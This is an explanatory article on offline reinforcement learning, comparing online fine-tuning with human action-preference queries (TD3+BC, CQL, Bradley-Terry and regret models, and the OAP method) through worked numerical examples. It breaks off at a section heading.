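# Human preference queries compared with online feedback for correcting reinforcement learning agents

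## How do values learned from fixed data go wrong, and what can correct them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns to choose actions that earn it rewards. Most methods learn by trial and error, but offline reinforcement learning trains the agent only on a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states, which may come from human operators, older controllers or hospital records. The resulting agent often overrates actions that do not appear in the recordings. The usual remedy is online fine-tuning, in which the agent trains further by acting in its environment and learning from the rewards and next states it observes. A newer alternative is the action preference query, in which a person, or a model standing in for a person, judges which of two actions is better in the same state. This does not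 require the agent to act.

### From rewards to Q-values

A state $s$ describes the agent's situation, an action $a$ is something the agent can do there, and a reward $r$ is the number it receives for doing it. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles and speeds, and the action might be a set of motor torques. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

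A good policy earns a high discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, give the identity on which most of the algorithms rest:

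$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy chooses there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of taking $a'$ in $s'$.

In practice the true Q-values are unknown, so a neural network called the critic estimates them. For each recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$, the Bellman update moves the critic's estimate for $(s,a)$ towards the target

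$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

A second step changes the policy so that it chooses actions with high estimates, and training alternates between the two steps. The problem starts in the target, because the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the data, but the action $\pi(s')$ comes from the current policy and may not appear in the data.

### How one untried action spoils the estimates

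An out-of-distribution action is one unlike those recorded for similar states. For example, a delivery robot might have two states, A and B, and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. In A, it can stop, which ends the trip with a reward of 2, or continue to B for no reward. In B, it can steer left, which ends the trip with a reward of 1, or steer right, which tips it off a ledge for a reward of −5. The recordings include every action except steering right.

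| State and action | In the data? | True best value | Critic's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, stop | yes | 2 | 2 |
| A, go on | yes | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| B, steer left | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B, steer right | no | −5 | 3 |

The recordings keep the estimate for steering left at 1. No data constrains the estimate for steering right, so the network outputs whatever its weights happen to produce, here 3. The policy step then picks steering right, because 3 is more than 1. At the next Bellman update, the target for going on from A becomes 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, when it should be 0.9. Because 2.7 exceeds the 2 for stopping, the policy changes in A as well. When deployed, the robot drives to B, turns right and falls, for a return of −4.5, even though the recordings contained enough information to earn 2.

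The training loss does not reveal the error. It is zero because every recorded step in the table satisfies its Bellman target exactly. Another million recordings of left turns would not correct the error either. It can occur even if the critic has no general tendency to overestimate. The critic's estimates for untried actions may be too high as often as too low, but the policy step selects the highest estimate, which is often the one with the largest upward error.

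Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put a bound on the spread. Let $\zeta_k$ be the gap between the critic's estimate after $k$ rounds and the best achievable value, and $\delta_k$ the new error from round $k$. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

The worst error at the next state, slightly discounted, adds to any new error at the current one. Discounting does little to limit this in long tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, more than a third of an error can remain after it is carried back a hundred steps. The same researchers trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its Q-values were large and positive while its actual returns were negative, and adding more recordings did not close the gap.

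*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes two agents trained side by side on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the same algorithm and the same data. One agent chose the actions that filled the data set, and the other never acted. The agent that never acted did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Since both learned from identical records, missing information can't fully explain the difference. When the acting agent made mistakes, the results entered the data, and the next updates could correct them.

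### Two ways of being cautious

Offline methods cannot find out what an untried action is worth, so most discourage such actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) sorts these methods into two broad families. Policy constraint adds a training penalty that keeps the agent's actions close to reference actions, normally the recorded ones. Value regularization lowers the critic's estimates for actions the data do not support.

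The simplest well-known policy constraint is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It takes TD3, an existing online algorithm, and adds a term for behaviour cloning, which means plain imitation of the recorded actions. Write $\hat a$ for the action the policy would choose in a recorded state $s$, and $a$ for the action recorded there. Training adjusts the policy to make the following score as high as possible, on average over the data set $\mathcal{D}$:

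$$\lambda\,Q(s,\hat a) - (a-\hat a)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean } |Q(s,a)|}$$

The first term rewards actions with high estimates, and the second penalizes distance from the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the two terms in balance across tasks with different reward scales, and Fujimoto and Gu set $\alpha$ to 2.5. The critic is trained as in TD3. As described in *SelfBC* (2024), its target uses the smaller of two critics' estimates and adds a little noise to the policy's action.

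In the robot example, a full left turn is coded as −1 and a full right turn as +1. If the three recorded steps are equally common, the average recorded Q-value is 1.9, so $\lambda$ is about 1.32. Steering left scores 1.32. Steering right scores 1.32 × 3 minus a penalty of 4 for departing from the recorded action, which is just below zero, so the robot turns left. But the constraint is soft, and a high enough estimate can outweigh the penalty. If the critic had estimated the value of steering right as 10 instead of 3, the robot would have turned toward the ledge.

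Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, goes after the estimate itself. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual squared Bellman error. For each recorded state $s$, the penalty is

$$w\left(\log\left[\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}\right]-\bar Q_\beta(s)\right)$$

The weight $w$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\beta$ is the behaviour policy, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the recordings. The first part, a sum over every possible action $b$, is a smooth version of the maximum, so it tracks the highest estimate in each state. The second part, $\bar Q_\beta(s)$, is the average estimate for recorded actions. Training therefore lowers the highest estimates and raises those for recorded actions. In state B the penalty is log(e¹ + e³) − 1, about 2.13. Once the estimate for steering right drops to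 −2, the penalty falls to about 0.05. Recorded rewards limit how much the left turn's estimate can change, but nothing stops the right turn's from falling.

With a large enough weight on CQL's penalty, the critic's average estimate for the policy is at most the policy's true value. The CQL researchers proved this for tables, linear critics and some neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. They also compared predicted with actual returns on three Hopper data sets. Using the smaller of two critics' estimates, with no other safeguard against overestimation, overstated the return by 3.7 million to 26 trillion, while CQL understated it by 7 to 43. The overestimates also show why TD3+BC needs its imitation term, because adding a second critic is not enough to contain the error.

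### What caution gives up

Suppose the right turn in state B led to a shortcut worth 5 instead of a ledge. The recordings would be the same, so both methods would behave the same way. Caution means assuming that untried actions are bad. This is sensible for an agent that cannot test them, but it makes the agent avoid good ones as well as bad ones.

How much performance is lost to a policy constraint depends on the behaviour policy that produced the data. Levine and colleagues point out that this policy, and any policy close to it, may be much worse than the best policy the data could support. In their clearest example, the behaviour policy acts at random. The data then cover every action, so untried actions pose little risk, yet a constraint that matches the recorded distribution still forces the agent to act randomly. Loosening the constraint brings back the original error. In Fujimoto and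 Gu's tests, performance hardly changed between $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = 3$, but on some tasks it declined at 1, where imitation dominates, and at 4, where the critic dominates.

Scores on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, show the effect of data quality. On the simulated Walker2d robot, TD3+BC scored 1.4 when trained on recordings of a random policy, 79.7 on those of a middling policy and 105.7 on those of an expert. TD3+BC's constraint is not the only cause of the low score on random data, since CQL scored only 2.7 on the same data. Middling data can still produce a near-expert policy. On Hopper, TD3+BC scored 99.5 from recordings of a middling policy, while imitation scored 30.0 from the same recordings.

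CQL does not copy the behaviour policy directly, but its penalty still favours the actions in the recordings, including poor ones. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random recordings for two simulated robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random recordings grew.

An agent trained offline can also perform well on average but badly in some episodes. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of the final policies from every offline method they examined, including their own, varied widely from one episode to the next, while that of agents trained online did not.

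### Correction by acting

Online fine-tuning supplies the missing evidence. The robot turns right in B, falls, and receives a reward of −5. The next Bellman updates lower the estimate for that turn from 3, the policy switches to the left turn, and the estimate for going on from A falls back to 0.9. Overestimates tend to be corrected this way because they lead the agent to try the overvalued actions. Underestimates tend to persist because the agent avoids the undervalued actions. If CQL has lowered the estimate for a useful shortcut to −2, the agent won't take it unless something else, such as random exploration, makes it try.

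Extra online experience can help a lot even after an agent has learned from a large amount of recorded data. Levine and colleagues describe a robot-grasping system that learned from about 500,000 logged attempts and still improved considerably with online fine-tuning. However, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) report in *SMAC* that fine-tuning an offline agent often causes an immediate drop in performance. They also report that fine-tuning with TD3+BC can avoid the drop but tends to settle on weaker policies. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) attributes the drop to the shift from recorded to fresh data. De Lara and Shkurti suspect that a region of poor policies lies between the offline solution and the better online one, which is harder to fix. In their tests, a larger data set did not remove the drop.

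A temporary collapse in a simulator wastes computing time, but in a hospital it could kill a patient, and Levine and colleagues rule out deploying a partially trained treatment policy. Driving poses a similar problem because the agent would have to make some of its mistakes on the road to learn that they are mistakes. Live trials are often feasible in robotics, where the main obstacle is expense. A household robot would need many attempts at each skill in many different homes, and some failures would break things. Developers can move part of the training into simulation if they can build a simulator accurate enough for the task.

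### A reward, a demonstration or a choice

Three kinds of feedback could correct the robot's error in state B. The most direct is the reward for trying an action, although the robot has to fall to receive it. That reward, −5, goes straight into the Bellman update, and its effect then spreads back to A.

A demonstration shows the agent a good action without requiring it to try the bad one. If someone steers left, the agent can imitate that, but it doesn't learn the value of turning right. The usefulness of demonstrations also depends heavily on where they take place. Levine and colleagues give the standard bounds for an agent that learns from correct action labels and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in its training set. Over $H$ steps, the bound on its expected mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$ if the labels cover only recorded states, and with $H\epsilon$ if they cover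 the states its own policy visits. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 100 mistakes against 1, ignoring a constant factor. The first bound is larger because one mistake can carry the agent into unfamiliar states, where it keeps making mistakes. Collecting labels for those states normally means letting the agent run.

Choosing between two actions requires less of a person. Shown state B, they only have to say that left is better than right. They don't need to be able to steer the robot or assign a number to the fall. Their answer can rule out the ledge before the robot goes near it, and one method described later adds such answers to TD3+BC. But the answer doesn't provide the number that the Bellman update needs to correct the value of 2.7 in state A.

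## What does a choice between two actions tell a learner, and what does it leave out?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query*, write the judge's answer to an action preference query as a function $G$. It takes a recorded state $s$, the action $a$ recorded there and the action $\pi(s)$ that the agent's current policy would choose, and it returns the better of the two:

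$$\tilde a = G(s,a,\pi(s)) = \arg\max_{a' \in \{a,\,\pi(s)\}} Q^{E}(s,a')$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the preferred action, and $Q^{E}$ is the judge's estimate of each action's value. In the experiments, the judge, or preference oracle, is the value function of an expert policy trained beforehand, but a person could fill the same role. A query spares the agent live trials and doesn't need the reward function that online fine-tuning requires to score each step.

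### Actions, states and trajectories

Learners can also use comparisons of states or trajectories, which *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes from comparisons of actions. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. For the delivery robot in the previous section, a person comparing actions chooses whether the robot should stop or go on in state A. A person comparing states chooses whether it is better for the robot to be in A or in B. A person comparing trajectories chooses between two trips, such as one that ends with a stop in A and one that continues to B and turns left.

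Trajectories are the easiest to judge because the judge can see the outcome. They are also the hardest to learn from, since the algorithm has to work out which of the many actions made one trajectory better. Action comparisons are harder to judge because the judge has to foresee where each action leads, but the learner only has to pick the preferred action in each state. State comparisons connect distant parts of a task, although a learner needs to know which actions lead to which states before it can turn those comparisons into a policy.

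Wirth and colleagues therefore call action comparisons demanding for the judge. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) says that comparing actions is often easier for people than scoring an action or demonstrating the whole task. The two claims are compatible, because Wirth and colleagues contrast action queries with other kinds of comparison, while Zhou, Luo and Huang contrast them with scores and demonstrations. The difficulty of a query also depends on the state. Anyone can see that the robot should not drive off a ledge, but whether it should go on from A depends on what it will do when it reaches B.

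### From a choice to a difference in value

Judges are not perfectly consistent, so a learner needs a model of how their choices relate to the values behind them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ a logistic function of the difference in value:

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\right]\right)}$$

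Under a logistic curve, two equally good actions are each chosen half the time. The better action is chosen 73% of the time with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2, and 95% with a lead of 3. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) allows a wider family of curves that includes the logistic one. It also uses a difference in Q-values as the curve's input.

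The formula uses only the difference between the two values, so a judge comparing values of 5 and 3 behaves exactly like one comparing 105 and 103. A learner therefore cannot recover the absolute level of the values from such answers, however many it collects.

The learner can estimate the size of the gap between two actions because judges are inconsistent. If judges choose $a$ in 88 of 100 cases, the gap under the model is about 2. A judge who never erred would choose $a$ every time whether the gap were 0.01 or 50, so the answers would show only the order of the two actions. Even the gap estimated from inconsistent answers is in units set by the judge's consistency. If the gap were half as large and the judge twice as sensitive, the judge would choose $a$ just as often, so the learner can't put the gap on the scale of the recorded rewards without more information.

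### One trial, one reward label, one preference

Suppose that in some state the recorded action ends the task with a reward of 5, and the critic has learned this value correctly. The agent prefers a different action, which the critic estimates at 9. That action gives a reward of 1.2 and leads to a state worth 2, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth only 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.

If the agent tries its action once, it receives the reward of 1.2 and observes the next state. The Bellman target is then 3 if the critic's value for that state is correct. If the critic's value is too high, at 8, the target is 1.2 + 7.2 = 8.4. Most of the error then remains, and the agent has to keep acting from that state to remove it.

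A reward label gives only the reward, 1.2, because the person scoring the action does not run it. Without a next state, the learner cannot compute a target. The estimate of 9 could still be right if the action led to a state worth about 8.7.

From a preference, the learner finds out that the recorded action is better. Because that action is worth 5, the estimate of 9 for the rejected action must be at least 4 too high, but the true value could be 4.9 or −500. If the policy follows the preference and takes the recorded action, the next Bellman update for the preceding state uses the 5, which came from the recordings. In the robot example, ruling out the right turn in B also brings the estimate for going on from A back to 0.9. The critic's estimate for the rejected action is still wrong, but the error does no harm as long as the policy avoids that action.

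The outcome is different if the agent's action is truly worth 8. Suppose it gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state worth 10, or 9 after discounting, so its value is −1 + 9 = 8. The critic's estimate is still 9.

| Feedback | Agent's action worth 3 | Agent's action worth 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One online trial | Reward 1.2, and the next state | Reward −1, and the next state |
| One reward label | 1.2 | −1 |
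| One preference | Worse than the recorded action, so below 5 | Better than the recorded action, so above 5 |

Now the judge correctly endorses the agent's action. The policy keeps choosing it, so the Bellman updates keep using the estimate of 9. An earlier action that leads to this state with no immediate reward gets a target of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of the correct 7.2. If the agent could have stopped at that earlier point for 7.5, it now wrongly continues, even though every answer it received was correct. Zhou and colleagues warn that some value regularization methods can enlarge the error. These methods use a training penalty that raises the estimates of preferred actions, including actions far from the data, where nothing limits the estimates.

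The reward labels in the table rank the two cases in the wrong order. The action worth 3 has an immediate reward of 1.2, while the action worth 8 has an immediate reward of −1. A reward covers a single step, so the learner has to add up later rewards itself, whereas a preference based on long-run value already accounts for them. According to Wirth and colleagues, earlier work on giving agents advice found that feedback about immediate reward was hard to use and recommended feedback about long-run return. They suggest that this is because a short-term preference applies only to its own state, so the learner can't use it to judge whether a small sacrifice there is worth making for a gain elsewhere.

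### Which future does the judge assume?

A judge who compares two actions by their long-run consequences has to assume a policy for later steps, and a different policy can change which action the judge prefers.

In one version of the robot's task, the robot can stop in state A for a reward of 2 or continue to B for no reward. In B, a left turn is worth 1 and a right turn leads to a shortcut worth 5. The agent has learned to be cautious and always turns left. The judge, driving the robot by hand, would find the shortcut about half the time.

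| Assumed future after going on | Value of going on | Better action | Chance of answering "go on" (Bradley-Terry) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal play | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | Go on | 92% |
| The judge's own play | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | Go on | 67% |
| The agent's current policy | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Stop | 25% |

Each of these answers is correct under its own assumption about what the agent will do later. If the agent follows the advice based on optimal play but still turns left in B, it earns 0.9 when it could have earned 2. Advice based on the agent's current policy avoids that loss, but it goes out of date once the agent discovers the shortcut. A learner that continues to train on old answers would then keep stopping in A.

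Most work on action queries assumes that the judge would act from the second step onward. Yang and colleagues use an expert's Q-function and Zhou and colleagues use a stronger policy's, so both assume that a more capable agent takes over after the first action. Sekhari and colleagues make this assumption explicit by having their expert prefer the action with the higher future reward under the expert's own policy. They prove that the learner can sometimes outperform the expert. This is possible because people can recognize a better move than the one they would have made, and an agent that takes the better move at every step accumulates those improvements.

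A query can also specify what the agent does after each action. One method in the survey by Wirth and colleagues follows each action with sample runs of a given policy and has the judge compare the results, so the judge doesn't need to know how an expert would continue. But producing the runs requires either a simulator or a live agent, and the queries were meant to avoid live trials.

If nobody records which future a judge assumed when answering, the learner may treat disagreement between answers as chance. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with data from two policies. The data favour one state, with a score of 10, under the weaker policy and another, with a score of 20, under the optimal policy. A learner that attributes all the data to the optimal policy treats the conflict as randomness in the environment, and so misjudges how the task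 works. The paper proposes labelling each piece of data with the policy that produced it. The same error could occur in state A if some judges assumed optimal play and others assumed the agent's own play.

Judges may also be wrong about the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly, with a small penalty for each step. The judge chooses between a path that takes one step left, to the edge of the grid, and a path that takes two steps toward the treasure. Most people would choose the two steps. Someone with the same goal who believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out on the right beside the treasure, would choose the single step. A learner with a correct model of the grid, if it assumes the judge shares that model, would wrongly conclude from this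 choice that there is something valuable at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling a choice as the reward within the path plus the judge's own estimate of what follows:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner fits the reward $r$ and the judge's expectations $V$ as separate functions, so a mistaken belief about the left edge affects $V$ but not $r$. Under two assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, the recovered reward provably expresses the person's real goals even when their beliefs are false. This helps when the aim is to learn what people value, but it helps less when the query is only about which action to take, because a person who answers from a false belief still recommends the wrong action.

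### Do people judge the rewards or the decision?

Whether people take the future into account at all is an empirical question, and until recently most algorithms assumed that they did not. The standard assumption is the partial-return model. It applies to segments, short stretches of behaviour, and says that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. With $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the two segments:

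$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that the partial-return model, which compares only the reward accumulated so far, misses what people care about. In one of its examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The model favours the first car because it has lost no reward yet, but most people would presumably choose the second.

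Their alternative is the regret model, which scores a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the value of a state under optimal play, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that state and playing optimally afterwards. The regret of an action is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, which is zero for the best action and positive for every other action. People are more likely to prefer the segment with less regret, with the probability again given by a logistic curve.

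When a query compares two actions in the same state, the $V^*(s)$ terms in the regret model cancel, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula with optimal Q-values. The partial-return model compares only the immediate rewards. In the case where the agent's action has an immediate reward of −1 and an optimal Q-value of 8, while the recorded action has a reward of 5 and ends the task, the regret model gives the agent's action a 95% chance of being preferred. The partial-return model gives it about 0.2%.

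To see which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the reward, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed it by small amounts. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

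Each model's fit was measured by its average log loss on choices held out from fitting, where lower is better. The regret model scored 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for coin-flipping. Roughly, the regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of 57%, against 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin. The regret model is better, but neither predicts individual choices well. A separate test gives more direct evidence against partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van better placed.

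The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model when learning from small sets of human choices. With large sets, both models reached near-optimal performance, but the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than acting at random without that data. Based on these findings, the 2025 paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* simulates human answers using regret instead of summed reward.

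This evidence comes from one small game with no randomness, played by people who had just learned its rules, and it concerns segments rather than single actions. The regret model also assumes that judges can tell good decisions from bad ones. *SP3O* (2026) criticizes this model for requiring judges to know or estimate how much worse each action is than the best one, and proposes a model between the two that requires less knowledge of them.

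The criteria people use to choose can also change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people toward a chosen preference model in three ways. Displaying each segment's regret or summed reward brought answers close to the target model, and so did training people to follow it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models and settings but not for others. When people had to apply their training to a new task, they no longer conformed to one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. The writer of an action query therefore has some control over which future the judges assume, and should at least state that future in the question.

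### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people answer by regret, an algorithm that treats their answers as evidence about reward learns something else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

This is regret with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest.

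Using the exact advantage as a reward does surprisingly little harm. The best reward available in every state is zero, so the best possible return from every state is also zero. Future rewards therefore don't affect which action is best, and the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal whatever the discount factor. This may explain why algorithms built on the partial-return model have worked well even though the model fits human choices poorly. Training a policy on this reward is wasted effort, though, since the agent could pick the action with the highest advantage directly.

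Treating learned advantages as reward can make an agent behave badly, because the preference data don't determine where zero lies. Adding the same constant to every advantage leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If the learned values around some loop of states add up to more than zero, an agent that treats them as reward will circle forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, it will try to end the task quickly, even when it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the learned advantage as reward changed performance in 75, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those. Adding examples that continue past the end of the task, with no further events and zero reward, moved the learned values closer to the correct ones.

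An offline agent faces a further difficulty because its critic has also learned from real rewards. Suppose the agent's action is worth 3 and the recorded action is worth 5, so the advantage of the agent's action is −2. If a programmer uses that −2 in the Bellman update in place of the reward of 1.2, the target becomes −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2 instead of the true value of 3. The advantage already includes the consequences of the action, and the update counts them again when it adds the discounted value of the next state.

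### Winning often and earning more

When outcomes are random, a judge can compare either the outcomes that occurred or the actions' average outcomes. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example in which these comparisons favor different actions. One action always gives a reward of 0. The other gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, so its mean is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If judges see one outcome of each action and pick the better, they prefer the risky action 90% of the time. A learner that updates on these comparisons moves toward the risky action, although the safe one maximizes average reward.

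More comparisons do not help, because a loss of 20 counts the same as a loss of 0.1 in each one. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a 90% win rate, the risky action scores about 2.2 higher than the alternative, although its average reward is 1.1 lower. A single online trial would probably mislead the agent too, since the risky action gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten, but the average over many trials approaches −1.1 because it includes the full size of each loss. Numerical rewards do not always prevent the mistake, however. Yu also tested GRPO, a popular training algorithm that rescales rewards by their spread within a group of attempts, and the agent chose the risky action in all 20 runs.

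Knox and colleagues (2022) use a similar gamble to show that comparing outcomes can fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. A risky action has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and a safe action yields 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss. Someone who judges by regret gives different answers, because regret measures how good the decision to gamble was, regardless of how the gamble turned out.

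Judges answer an action preference query before either action has an outcome, so a lucky outcome can't sway them. They still have to weigh a rare disaster against a frequent small gain. An expert's Q-function does this automatically because it estimates an average over possible outcomes. Experiments that use a Q-function as the judge, like those of Yang and colleagues, therefore can't show whether people would weigh the risks the same way.

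## How can action preferences steer an agent trained on fixed data?

Yang and colleagues presented Offline-with-Action-Preferences (OAP), a method that uses preference queries in place of online fine-tuning, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They argue that these queries "can be equally or even more helpful" than live trials for correcting the estimates of untried actions, and they report higher average scores than online fine-tuning. OAP runs on top of an existing offline algorithm, TD3+BC in most of their experiments. It changes the action that the policy constraint pulls the agent towards, without changing how the critic is trained.

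### The training loop

TD3+BC pulls the agent towards the recorded action $a$ in every recorded state. OAP pulls it towards a target action $\tilde a$, which it stores separately for each state. All the targets start out equal to the recorded actions, so the first 100,000 training steps are ordinary TD3+BC. Then comes a round of queries:

1. The program computes the current policy's action in every recorded state and ranks the states by the squared distance $(\pi(s)-a)^2$.
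2. The preference oracle compares the two actions in the 10,000 states with the largest distances. States it has not yet judged get priority.
3. RankNet, a small neural network, trains on all the answers collected so far.
4. RankNet compares the two actions in the remaining states.

In each state the winner becomes the new target. RankNet picks it by the same rule as the oracle, but with its own score $f$ in place of the expert's value function $Q^{E}$:

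$$\tilde a = \arg\max_{a'\in\{a,\,\pi(s)\}} f(s,a')$$

The policy then trains for another 100,000 steps before the next round. Ten rounds use up the budget of 100,000 queries, which Yang and colleagues set equal to the number of live steps they allowed for online fine-tuning. They start with the largest distances because those actions are the most exposed to the critic's errors. In a data set of a million steps, the oracle judges at most a tenth of the states, and RankNet labels the rest.

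### How RankNet fills in the missing answers

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet at Microsoft to put search results in order. It gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability, using the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model. In OAP an item is an action in a given state. With $o = f(s,a) - f(s,\pi(s))$, the probability that the recorded action wins and the training loss are

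$$P = \frac{e^{o}}{1+e^{o}}, \qquad C = -\bar P \log P - (1-\bar P)\log(1-P)$$

The label $\bar P$ is 1 if the oracle chose the recorded action and 0 if it chose the agent's. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the recorded action scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.13 when the oracle agrees and 2.13 when it disagrees. Training raises the score of the action the oracle chose and lowers the score of the other. Burges and colleagues point out that the loss grows only linearly as a score gets more wrong, so bad labels probably do less damage than they would under a squared error.

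Like any scores learned only from comparisons, RankNet's have no absolute level, so they would be useless in a Bellman target.

RankNet's accuracy in states the oracle never saw depends on how regular the oracle's preferences are. Burges and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 features. When a small random neural network generated the true ranking, RankNet ordered 82% of new pairs correctly after training on 100 examples and 98% after training on 12,500. When a random polynomial generated the ranking, the figures were 60% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. RankNet's accuracy on an expert's preferences about the joint torques of a walking robot could fall anywhere in that range. Zhou and colleagues doubt that this kind of labelling can capture complicated preferences, especially when actions are continuous.

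OAP also trains RankNet on an unusual sample, because the oracle judges the pairs of actions that lie furthest apart. RankNet then has to label pairs of closer actions, which are probably harder to tell apart. Mistakes on those pairs should do less harm, though, because the wrong target is never far from the right one.

### One update, worked through

With the new target in place, training adjusts the policy to make this score as high as possible:

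$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-\tilde a)^2$$

The only change from TD3+BC is $\tilde a$ in place of $a$. Suppose the action is a single number between −1 and 1, such as a steering angle. The recorded action is 0.2, and the policy currently chooses 0.6. The critic's estimate rises by 1 for each unit of steering to the right, and the average size of the recorded Q-values is 5, so $\lambda$ = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The force on the action is the derivative of the score:

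$$\lambda\,\frac{dQ}{da} - 2\,(\pi(s)-\tilde a)$$

| Oracle's choice | Target | Force from the critic | Force from the constraint | Action after a step of size 0.1 | Where the action settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded action | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.8 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent's action | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The last column assumes that the critic's slope stays the same and that no other state affects the action.

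The first row is exactly what TD3+BC does without any preference queries. An answer in favour of the recorded action keeps the old constraint, or restores it if an earlier round had moved the target, but never makes it stronger. OAP therefore differs from TD3+BC only through answers that favour the agent's own action.

This limits how well OAP can correct a badly overrated action. If the critic estimates the value of turning right in the delivery robot's state B at 10, a robot trained with TD3+BC drives off the ledge. The oracle correctly prefers the left turn, but this preference doesn't change the target, so the robot still drives off under OAP.

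In the second row, the action settles at 0.85, although the oracle only compared 0.2 with 0.6. The next label for this state will compare 0.85 with 0.2, because OAP always compares against the recorded action. If 0.6 was the best action and 0.85 is even slightly better than 0.2, the target moves from 0.6 to a worse action. If 0.85 is worse than 0.2, the target returns to 0.2.

Targets can also become outdated because each one stays fixed between rounds while the policy keeps changing. Zhou and colleagues argue that old preferences can hold back a policy that has since learned something better.

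### What reaches the critic

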